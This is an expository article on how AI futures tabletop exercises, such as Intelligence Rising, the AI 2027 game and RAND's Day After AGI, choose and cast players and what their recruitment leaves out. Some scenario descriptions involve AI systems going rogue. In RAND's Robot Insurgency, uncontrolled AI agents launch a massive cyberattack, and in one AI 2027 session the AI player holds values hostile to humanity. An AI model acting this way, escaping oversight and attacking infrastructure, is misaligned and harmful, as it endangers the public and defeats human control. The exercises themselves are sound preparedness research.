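# Who plays in AI futures exercises: selecting participants and assigning roles

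## What an AI futures exercise is and where the choice of players enters

An AI futures exercise is a role-playing session in which people act out how governments, companies and sometimes AI systems might behave as AI becomes much more capable. Most are tabletop exercises, in which a facilitator describes a situation and the players respond in role as it unfolds turn by turn. The method descends from military wargaming, which *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces to Prussia in the late eighteenth century.

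A typical session opens with a scenario, such as a world two years from now in which one American company has pulled well ahead of its rivals. Each player has a role, the actor they represent, such as a president or a chief executive. The players negotiate, often in corners and side rooms, and then commit to actions, some in public and some in secret. Adjudication is the step of deciding what those actions lead to. Depending on the game, it rests on written rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement. The facilitator then describes the changed world and the next turn begins. After the last turn, the players drop their roles for a closing discussion, the debrief. During the debrief in the sessions that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden, and players recorded any rulings they disagreed with.

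Players invent most of what happens in an AI futures exercise. A person at the table, not a model, decides what a US president does when a Chinese laboratory takes the lead, and a different person might decide otherwise under the same scenario and rules.

Edward Parson, who works on environmental policy and negotiation, set out in 1996 when this is worth the trouble. As Avin and colleagues report his view, the stakes should justify a large investment in understanding the decision, and the problem should be too complex for standard decision-making procedures. He then gives three conditions:

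1. The key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
2. The options open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

Advanced AI fits all of these fairly well. Whether a company races depends on what its rivals and government do, and nobody has a settled list of options for a government when a domestic firm announces human-level AI. Avin and colleagues add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that people expect large changes and that the decision makers are in conflict.

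They leave out another of Armstrong's conditions. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) argues that the method works best when only a few parties interact, ideally two, because many viewpoints are hard to match to reality. His example is the mock party convention at Washington and Lee University, which through 1984 picked 13 of 18 US presidential candidates correctly. In the 12 contests for which opinion polls existed, the convention and the polls each got eight right, so role-playing was no more accurate than polling. On Parson's reasoning, the many organisations involved in AI are a reason to explore the subject through role-play, but on Armstrong's they are also a reason to distrust the result as a forecast.

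### Three formats

Intelligence Rising began as an unstructured role-play and took its structured form in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes four teams, two playing states (the US and China) and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two free-form policy actions, such as blockading Taiwan or offering visas to AI researchers. It also divides its research capacity across a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances are needed for others. According to the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins by building transformative AI safely or by getting far enough ahead of the others in military, cyber or soft power or in budget. Everyone loses if somebody builds the technology with too little safety work, or if global stability falls to zero. Dice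 settle many actions, with a five or a six counting as success, but players can attempt almost anything and the facilitator has to rule on it. Each turn represents two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where Avin developed the game.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its exercise on *AI 2027*, its own forecast, in which AI systems speed up AI research until superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Players hold individual roles. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part, describes about a dozen players around a conference table, including a US president, the president's chief of staff and a man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each round takes half an hour and covers a few months, during which AI abilities grow at the pace of the forecast. One player plays the AI. In Adler's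 session, a dice roll gave the AI starting values that were bad for humanity.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs the Day After AGI exercises. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which by one common definition is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that recommends a response to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the committee first faces a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, then learns in the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND's staff prepare both turns beforehand, so the exercise needs little adjudication. Its product is the discussion,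 which notetakers record. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with officials playing cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

### One decision, three choices by the organisers

Organisers choose whom to invite, which role each person gets, and how closely the role binds that person. Much depends on each choice. For example, a company might have a powerful new system ready to deploy, but its safety tests have found something worrying and a rival is close behind. The player acting as chief executive can deploy the system or wait. That player might be a student, a safety researcher from a university, or an executive from an AI company.

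In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, no team delayed deploying the most advanced kind of AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. Many of those players already knew about AI safety. This result may not show how companies behave under pressure, because teams often reached that technology on the final turn, when the rules leave no later turn in which a cautious team could benefit from waiting. The companies' decisions also depended on the particular people playing them.

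The choice of players determines what knowledge and beliefs can enter the exercise. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory can do. The student may therefore deploy because he never thought of a limited release to a few customers. The researcher knows how safety tests fail, and the executive knows what the board would say. Beliefs matter too. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in the *Infinite Potential* report on the Two Moonshots scenario, found that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety risks tended to favour an understanding with Beijing, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. These are observations from discussions,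 where people may also find reasons for a policy they already like, but everyone was responding to the same scenario.

The next step is casting, which means matching people to roles. If the researcher plays the company, the executive might play the US president, and the player who knows most about how companies work would then not be playing one. The role also affects the judgment of the person playing it. Armstrong cites a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people with identical data made substantially different forecasts depending on whether they played a "cost analyst" or a "market analyst". A safety researcher playing the chief executive may argue for deployment with more conviction than she expected. But she may not, because the experiment dealt with business estimates, and someone who has spent years worrying about AI risk is probably harder to sway.

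Last, the organisers' instructions can change what a player decides. If they tell the researcher to decide as she herself would in the job, she waits. If they tell her to do what the real chief executive would do, she deploys, because she thinks such people are reckless. She also deploys if they give her a prescribed disposition, a fixed set of beliefs for the role, under which the chief executive considers the danger exaggerated. The notes for both of those runs will read "the company deployed", although the first decision reflects her opinion of executives and the second reflects the organisers' own premise. Under the first two instructions, the student would be guessing, while the executive would act in nearly the same way, though he might be more careful than usual in front of an audience.

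Existing formats differ a good deal in how they ask players to play their roles. The briefing slides for Intelligence Rising tell players to embody the character and act as it might act. In an earlier version of the game, Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic but not too cautious. Their rule of thumb was that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening. RAND's organisers want only "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests and responsibilities of an office without being bound by them or by the manner of anyone who has held it. Armstrong did not know which kind of instruction gives better forecasts. He cites a 1984 study by Kipper and Har-Even in which the choice substantially changed the outcomes, and he advises running some sessions with each kind and trusting the results less where they differ.

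The format also determines who decides for the company. A company team in Intelligence Rising most often has two or three members, so the student, the researcher and the executive could play the company together and debate its decisions. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person makes the decisions for a role. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, nobody plays the company. Participants learn that it claims to have reached AGI and is requesting government support, and the executive would hear this as a member of the committee.

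### What the session is for

The right choice among the student, the researcher and the executive depends on the session's purpose. Teaching the players, exploring possibilities, preparing institutions and forecasting decisions call for different people, but organisers tend to name several of these purposes at once.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game. CSER says one of the game's functions is to make very advanced AI and its risks feel more plausible to government and corporate policy teams and to students. A good player for this purpose has much to learn and will later be in a position to use it. Students fit this description, and it hardly matters whether they play a chief executive convincingly as long as they learn why deployment was tempting. It is less clear that a teaching game suits senior players. Parson doubted that games could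 do much to instruct decision makers in a complex problem, according to a blog post on his chapter, *Parson: What Can you Learn from a Game?* (2007). Such teaching assumes that the designers have built in something true and important, and that it isn't outweighed in practice by factors the players understand better. An executive, for example, may know that real companies don't work like the one in the game.

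Exploratory exercises aim to turn up moves and consequences that planners had missed, and one good find in twenty sessions may justify the effort. The players should differ from one another and be willing to try things, but they need not be representative of any group. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad mix of participants because the effects of AGI are so uncertain. Parson thought most of the value of past games lay in exploration, and that it required a critical debrief in which players test the game's lessons against their own knowledge and experience. This is a reason to include some people who know enough to say that a ruling was wrong. All three candidates could usefully play the chief executive in different runs. The number who deployed would mean little, because the organisers picked them for their differences.

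Rich Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they produce a list of the capabilities and plans that players found they lacked. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, players wanted a way to shut down particular robots and control systems without shutting down all of them. In the Viral Uplift scenario, about an AI-generated virus, players put better biological surveillance and early warning first (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). The best players for this purpose are people from the institutions that would have to respond, because they know which tools exist and can take the list of missing ones back to their colleagues. The student is a poor choice because he can't notice that a procedure is missing if he has never heard of it. The executive is useful even though there is no company role to play, because several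 of the gaps concern how government and AI companies would work together.

Forecasting sets the hardest standard because the player has to make the same decision as the real decision maker would. Armstrong reports some evidence that role-play can do this. Across five actual situations, role-players were right in 56% of 143 predictions, compared with 16% of 172 for experts giving unaided opinions. Five situations is a small sample, even with many predictions about each. Most of the research also used cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and Armstrong warns that they may have picked cases likely to surprise experts.

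He also found that the little evidence on casting suggested it was not critical. He advises using people similar to the real decision makers if that is cheap, and somewhat similar people otherwise. This is encouraging for anyone who can't get a chief executive, but he was thinking of conflicts such as a union facing an employer, which most adults can imagine being part of. They may find it harder to imagine deciding whether to release an AI system more capable than any before it, so casting may matter more there.

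Forecasting also takes repetition. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another. He treats the share of sessions with a given outcome as its probability, so a strike in four out of five sessions means an 80% chance of a strike. The 43 games without a delayed deployment may not justify the near-certain forecast of deployment that this calculation would give, because most of the groups came from outside AI companies and the game was mainly meant to teach them.

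## Who has played so far and how they were recruited

The fullest published record of who plays comes from Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, with the date, location and kind of group for each, and whether the group paid. They left out games with a "policy tree", a mechanic the designers added in 2023. Five of the games took place at conferences, among people who hadn't met before. Existing groups arranged the other 38 for their own members.

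| Kind of group | Games | Paid games |
|---|---|---|
| University course | 7 | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 | 4 |
| Training course outside a university | 6 | 4 |
| Student group | 6 | 3 |
| Conference | 5 | 1 |
| AI company | 4 | 2 |
| Academic group | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance company | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

Courses and student groups make up half of the 38 on the list. No government department appears there, unless one is among the three groups the facilitators classed as "other". CSER describes the game as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions, but many of the people who played it were not decision-makers, though they may become so later.

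The paper's text gives 22 paid workshops and 17 unpaid ones, which makes 39 games when there should be 38. The list of games explains the difference, because it includes a paid conference game in the United States in March 2023, while the text treats all conference games as unpaid. Without that game, 21 of the 38 groups paid. Fourteen of those were courses or student groups and only three were companies, so the paid games were not mainly for businesses.

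The five conference games had 20 to 60 players each, and the 38 group games had 4 to 20, usually 8 to 12. The paper gives no total, but at the usual size the group games would have had roughly 300 to 460 players altogether, and the conference games another 100 to 300. Conference attendees may therefore make up between a fifth and a half of all players. All five conferences belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and are generally very interested in AI risk.

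The figures on expertise are also counts of games, not people. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so. Together these make up 58% of the games. A further 14 included at least a couple of people who worked in these fields or were training to, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that at least 39 games included players with expert knowledge. This is generous, because someone halfway through a governance course may know little about how a company decides to release a model. The figures also combine development with governance, so we can't tell how many games had a majority of people who build AI. The counts probably rest partly on memory, because the facilitators filled in their form for recording the group and events of each game for only 17 of the 43.

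Players were recruited by word of mouth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, as a result, the groups tended to share an interest in AI strategy and AI risk. The games were also concentrated geographically, with 21 in the UK, 7 in the US, 3 in Belgium, 2 in Sweden, 1 each in France and Singapore, and 8 fully remote. None of the listed locations is in China, although one of the four teams plays the Chinese state. Players tended to be young, well educated, affluent, and from Europe and North America. New facilitators came through existing facilitators' professional networks, so facilitators may not have been well placed to notice what the players were missing.

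### RAND's invitations

RAND picks its players individually, for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. It ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of who took part, which appears here with totals added.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
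|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior RAND or other analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior RAND or other analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current or former officials held 17 of the 50 places, or about a third. But 11 of those places were in run 4, which had no analysts. In the other three runs, officials held 6 of the 39 places, and run 3 consisted mostly of junior analysts. So a statement that "participants" wanted some new government capability refers to different kinds of people depending on the run. The table also has no row for people from AI companies, though some could be among the "other analysts". This gap matters because players in these runs said the government would need the companies' help to analyse a rogue AI system.

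The text accompanying the table is harder to follow. According to Smith and colleagues, two groups included principals playing committee roles they knew from experience, and two groups mixed former principals with analysts. The table shows principals in only three groups, with none in run 3. Both can be right if one group fits both descriptions, for example if the three principals in run 2 played familiar roles alongside ten analysts. Some of the seven people counted as principals may not strictly have been principals, since the most senior former office the text mentions is deputy secretary, one rank below the cabinet members who sit on the real committee.

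Smith and colleagues describe how they built the list of officials to invite:

1. They started with people whose current office, or last office in government, had significant dealings with AI policy.
2. They added agencies with major national security responsibilities that AGI might affect.
3. They took recommendations from people they had already invited. They also approached policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, even if their most recent post had little to do with AI policy.
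4. They invited people whom RAND's own AI policy experts recommended.

The team sent invitations to the Departments of War (the renamed Department of Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and to the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials who came were mid-level or senior civil servants, but some were political appointees and several were military officers. The former officials had served under more than one administration and generally had at least five years in senior posts. The team also looked for analysts at RAND, other think tanks and universities who were familiar with AI and its implications for national security. It then scheduled each run for a date when it was confident that at least ten players with varied professional backgrounds would attend.

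This procedure is careful, and few organisers have described theirs in such detail, but it favours people who already care about AI. Only the second step, which selects people by what their agency does, could easily bring in someone who has never given AGI much thought. RAND wanted both technical and nontechnical policymakers, but describes even the nontechnical ones as interested in AI. Members of the real committee hold their seats because of their offices. In an actual crisis, some of them might be hearing about uncontrolled AI agents for the first time, and might spend the first half hour doubting that they are possible. A group recruited through these four steps would probably get past that doubt more quickly.

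RAND's other reports cover more players. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs with 119 participants, about twelve a run, and describe them as senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, and Girven writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with that scenario. The most uniformly senior groups were probably in Europe, where Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three sessions.

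Together, these reports cover a small part of RAND's exercises. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run its nine scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. Each exercise lasts two hours, so that is about 700 player places, or 13 to 14 per run. Girven lists technologists and industry leaders alongside the usual policymakers and researchers, so people from companies did play in some runs. The 50 places in the Robot Insurgency table are about 7% of the total, and there is no particular reason to think they are typical. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, which also mentions international partners among the players.

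### The AI Futures Project's players

Less is public about the exercise based on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project writes on its *About Us* page that it has run more than 30 iterations, and that past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most outside organisers would like to have researchers from the leading companies, because they know how the work is done and what their colleagues worry about. However, these researchers don't usually decide whether to release a model, just as congressional staffers don't vote on bills. The page gives no proportions, so it is unclear how many company researchers took part in a typical game.

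The AI Futures Project writes that "hundreds of different people" took part in the exercises that informed its forecast, *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* reports about 25 exercises. With 8 to 14 players each, they would have had 200 to 350 places, so the two figures are consistent if few people played more than once.

The early players matter more than usual because their games helped shape the forecast that became the exercise's starting point. Someone who plays now begins in a world where a US company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. It is unclear how much of that world came from the earlier players, since the forecast also drew on extrapolated trends and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. But if many of the early players expected a close race with China, later players may be inheriting that expectation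 as a fact of the scenario.

Anyone can fill in a form to request a session of the exercise or get help running one. Other groups also run it. A Montréal community for AI safety, ethics and governance, for example, offers tickets to a session on the event page *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The AI Futures Project seems to think its audience is too narrow, or at least too small. Its call for research fellows, on MATS's *AI Futures Project* page, lists expanding "the range of audiences that enjoy it" as a possible project. MATS pairs new AI safety and governance researchers with mentors, so whoever takes on that project will also come from the field.

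### Exercises inside the AI companies

The people who would make the decisions at an AI company have apparently been running exercises themselves. Curi (2026) reported in the October Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they are preparing for the public and political revolt after it. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

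Curi doesn't give the number of players or list any roles. It isn't clear that anyone plays a role, since "gaming out" a scenario can mean holding a planning meeting. Still, this is the only reported case in which executives at the leading companies are taking part themselves. Outside organisers have mostly had to run their exercises without them.

According to Curi, the companies' planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after such an event, and that an ageing Congress might not know enough to handle it. These are guesses about how people outside the company would behave, and it isn't public whether a former legislator or congressional staffer was there to challenge them. In RAND's fourth Robot Insurgency run, every player was a current or former official, and they had to guess about the companies in much the same way. The companies also have a stake in the outcome,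 and their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so what they learn may reach the public mostly as arguments about legislation.

### Whom each route reaches

Organisers have recruited players in seven main ways. The table's last column is inferred from how each route works, because nobody seems to have measured who stayed away.

| Route | Who chooses the players | Whom it reaches | Whom it tends to miss |
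|---|---|---|---|
| Client's request, often paid | The client | Colleagues in one organisation, including AI companies and insurers | The client's rivals and regulators; organisations with no interest in AI |
| Course | Whoever admits the students | People about to enter the field | People who hold power now |
| Conference | The attendees | Dozens of strangers at once | Anyone outside the community that holds the conference |
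| Referral | Earlier invitees and the organisers' colleagues | Busy people who ignore a letter from a stranger | People whom nobody in the network knows |
| Institutional invitation | The organisers, by the office a person holds | Officials with relevant duties | Agencies that seem unconnected with AI; people outside institutions |
| Open sign-up | The players | Interested people in one city | People who would never look for such an event |
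| Internal exercise | The company | Executives with real decisions to make | Everyone outside the company |

The recruitment routes overlap. The first two steps of RAND's procedure are an institutional invitation, and the last two are largely referral. Intelligence Rising was run for clients, but they had heard of it by word of mouth, so a new client was usually somebody's acquaintance. A long list of participating organisations can therefore look more varied than it is. A think tank, a student group and a training course may all have learned of the game from the same few people, and their members may have read the same books about AI.

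When a client books a game, the group is also unusually uniform. If the client is an insurance company, people who work in insurance play the US president, the Chinese leadership and both technology companies. They may bring useful knowledge of risk to those roles, but nobody present can point out when a ministry or an AI laboratory would act differently. This matters less in a teaching game than in one meant to support conclusions about governments.

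An institutional host can assemble a wider mix of participants. The full-day scenario exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, held in spring 2025, brought together people from government, academia and business. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, hosted it jointly with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Civil servants may find it easier to give up a day for an event hosted by the prime minister's own department than for one hosted by a think tank alone. But people may also speak more carefully in front of officials from the centre of government.

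Hardly any of these routes would bring in a Chinese official, and none of the published lists includes one. The routes also tend to miss people who think talk of AGI is mostly hype. They have little reason to buy a ticket or take a course on AGI, and their friends are less likely to recommend them. Yet they hold posts in every government, and many would have a say in a real crisis. To recruit them, an organiser will probably have to invite the holders of particular offices and describe the session as being about a cyberattack or a pandemic instead of AGI. At the effective altruism conferences, by contrast, nearly everyone already accepts that AGI is important. This may narrow what a group considers, though it also saves a lot of explaining.

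### What organisers usually don't publish

Exercises on other subjects show that fuller descriptions are possible. A forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, quotes the Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, on five exercises about how a second Trump administration might abuse its powers. The institute reported that the 175 players were Republicans, Democrats and independents, including veterans of the first Trump administration. It listed the offices they had held, such as governor, cabinet member and general, and separately the roles they played. The quoted passage doesn't give a count for each category, so readers can't tell how many players were Republicans. But party is an obvious thing to report for an exercise about politics. The equivalent for an AI exercise is what players believed about AI beforehand, which organisers seldom report. Asking players when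 they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it is would take two minutes.

Smith and colleagues explain whom they invited and why, but they also don't report how many people declined. If thirty officials declined and seventeen came, the seventeen may have been the ones who already took the scenario seriously. Organisers also don't usually count people who play more than once, so the Robot Insurgency table can only be read as 50 places, not 50 people.

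Reports also tend to leave out who played which role. RAND's table gives the make-up of each group but doesn't match participants to members of the committee. Readers learn that some principals had roles they knew, but not whether the defence secretary was played by a former Pentagon official or a junior analyst. This may not matter much for a list of missing capabilities, but it matters more if the finding is about what a particular office would do.

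Organisers have good reason to be discreet, because serving officials and company staff may come only if nobody can identify them. In a group of eleven with three principals, a few details could be enough to identify someone. Pooling the details across several runs would reduce that risk. Labelling the findings by run would also make sense, since it reveals nothing new about any individual. Smith and colleagues write, for instance, that players in two of the four runs chose to discuss how the public would react to the attack, but they don't say which two. If one of them was the run with eleven officials, people with government experience thought public panic worth the committee's time. If they were the two runs with the most junior analysts, the finding is much weaker evidence about what a government would discuss.

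## Why senior people are hard to seat and what organisers trade for them

The principals who would make the decisions in a real AI crisis, such as cabinet members and chief executives, rarely play in exercises about one. In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, at most seven of the 50 places went to current or former principals, although RAND had drawn up its invitations carefully. Organisers usually rely on stand-ins, who take a role when its real holder, or someone of that rank, is unavailable. Organisers can attract more senior players by giving something up, usually hours of play, the choice of subject or the freedom to report who said what.

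### What two hours can hold

RAND asks its players for two hours and no preparation, but it needs at least ten of them at once. If twelve officials accept and each has an 80% chance of turning up, the chance that at least ten arrive is only about 56%. For twelve analysts who each have a 95% chance, it is 98%. The officials' real odds are probably worse, because a crisis can call several of them away on the same afternoon. A minimum group size therefore tends to exclude the busiest people, even when they have all agreed to come.

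Smith and colleagues say the format is short so that the exercise can run many times with many kinds of people. A short format probably also attracts higher-ranking players. The European Union's first cyber war game, held in Tallinn, took only 90 minutes of officials' time, according to ITPro's *EU war game simulates cyber attack on military operations*. But no organiser seems to have published acceptance rates for two-hour and five-hour sessions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

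Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work". Video calls don't help either, because he finds that online players lose interest or start answering emails. He would like to run the game for people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, but they are much less likely than students to have a free afternoon.

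Shorter sessions also let RAND seat more people. Girven reports 1,400 player-hours, which filled about 700 places, or 13 or 14 per run. Games of four to five hours would have filled only 280 to 350 places with the same number of player-hours.

The short format leaves players little time to speak. If thirteen or fourteen people share 120 minutes, each gets about nine minutes, even without any briefings. If the two briefings and the facilitator's questions take half an hour, each player has less than seven minutes, or a little over three per turn. That is enough time for a principal to state a position, but hardly enough to work out a compromise with another department, see it fail and try something else.

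The players' decisions also have no consequences in the game. RAND writes both turns of Robot Insurgency in advance, so the second briefing is the same whether the committee recommended confronting China or working with it. The facilitator then asks the players to reconsider their earlier advice, but nobody plays China or an AI company, so nobody can exploit a mistake. The players' imaginary staff offer them courses of action, which saves time and resembles how real principals work, but means that RAND's writers have supplied many of the options. Only some runs include backcasting, in which players work out what could have prevented the crisis.

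A longer game gives players time to cause problems and then respond to them. *Beyond human control*, a feature that alibazdar (2025) posted, describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator was warning that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players still had several hours to respond, if the session ran to the usual length. A RAND exercise is about half over after an hour. This shorter format suits questions about what a committee needs to know in the first days of a crisis, but it can't show how a race between companies develops over several years.

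Some hosts get senior people for longer. In April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI spent half a day at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The first exercise in that series, which the Army secretary hosted in September 2025, drew about 15 chief executives. So chief executives will come to an AI exercise if the invitation is good enough. But the Army is a large potential customer, and in April it asked the executives to identify existing AI tools that could help defend its networks. A think tank can't offer that kind of business. Most AI futures exercises also need executives for a different question, which is what a company should do when its own system behaves dangerously, and the April exercise wasn't about that.

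### Secrets and legal limits

Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may hear classified information. An organiser who wants to use it must keep out everyone else, which usually means most academics, company staff and foreigners. If she invites them, officials can still attend but can't share anything classified.

This could distort the lists of missing capabilities that RAND collects. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs wanted a faster way to work out who was behind an AI-enabled cyberattack. With outside analysts at the table, an official who knew of a secret programme to do this, or of a more serious gap, would have had to keep quiet about it.

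Made-up intelligence reports, like the ones RAND writes, at least give everyone the same facts to discuss. Organisers could also hold both classified and unclassified sessions. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June calls for both kinds of exercise on advanced AI. If both groups played the same scenario, cleared staff could see what the unclassified group had missed, although they couldn't publish the comparison.

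Companies have their own secrets. An executive who plays an AI company realistically may reveal how bad a test result has to be before her employer delays a release, which competitors and regulators would like to know. Executives can avoid this problem by holding exercises in private, as the executives Curi reported on apparently do. Exercises run by outsiders therefore tend to lose the people who know about unreleased models and internal safety incidents, and hardly anyone else has that knowledge.

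The effect of legal and ethics rules is harder to document. US officials face limits on gifts from outside hosts, and competing companies have to be careful about discussing their commercial plans with each other. A company that sells to the government mustn't gain unfair influence over how the requirements are written. University researchers may need an ethics board's approval before they study how players behave.

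The Army's organisers seem to have had purchasing rules in mind. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, said the group wasn't there to write new requirements from scratch. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the Army's cyber forces, said he took away 19 items, none of them specific products. No published account mentions anyone declining an invitation on legal grounds. The officials most likely to be absent are those handling a contract with a participating company or investigating such a company.

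### Members of Congress, and an empty chair for Beijing

Serving legislators have played in at least one AI exercise. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), the players included the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. They played US officials and policy advisers in a crisis over Taiwan set in the summer of 2027.

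The organisers describe the rules and moves in CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first move, the American team spread its defences widely, while the attacker concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, so the attacker added to its targets the software and IT companies that connect shippers with their customers. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI logistics software.

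A politician's mistake in a game could end up in an opponent's campaign advertisement, as a line like "She left the ports exposed." Reporters could hear the opening remarks but then had to leave, so that lawmakers and staff could take part more candidly. CSIS published the moves as those of "the U.S. team" without attributing any to a person. The fear of looking foolish probably keeps away people who face an election or a confirmation hearing, and people who know little about AI and would rather not show it, though few would give that as their reason for declining. RAND's format carries less risk of embarrassment, because nobody wins or loses and all the players arrive unprepared.

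An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing, and no Chinese official took part in the game. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS notes that each defensive choice revealed the Americans' priorities to the attacker. A Chinese official in that seat would have watched members of Congress decide which parts of the transport network to leave undefended. The official would also have taken a risk, since others might have mistaken anything said in role for the Chinese government's position. Both sides would probably need permission from superiors who have little to gain by granting it.

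The problem is rivalry rather than nationality, since officials from allied countries do play together. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game about an Arctic crisis in which NATO defence attachés took part. An AI system played the adversary state in that game too. These exercises lack people who could tell American players that Beijing, or another rival government, would never act as it does in the game.

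No minister appears among the players in the published accounts of AI exercises from 2025 and 2026. This may change, because the G7's finance ministers approved tabletop drills on frontier AI in October 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). They had not announced a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*), and it is unclear whether they will play themselves or send deputies.

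### How organisers reached European officials and company staff

Shamir and colleagues filled 45 to 60 places with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in 2026. RAND Europe organised the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The material came from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. An official can more easily justify spending an afternoon with another government's experts than playing a game, so the partners may have mattered as much as the format.

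In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. This was awkward for the officials because their own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve much.

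In these sessions, the officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because no agreed threshold existed. They could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a product it had paid for. An analyst could have pointed this out, but these officials work for governments that might one day have to make such an admission. Their priorities included agreed thresholds, independent technical staff and regular information from developers.

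Shamir and colleagues pool the results of the three sessions, so readers can't tell whether French officials, whose country has a prominent AI company in Mistral, were gentler with the fictional national champion than Dutch officials were. Pooling may have made it easier to get officials to attend, though, because it prevents anyone from using the report to embarrass a particular government.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) solved a different problem in June 2024, when it brought competing companies together for a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts took part. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The players worked through how their organisations would share information and respond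 together to a security incident in an AI system.

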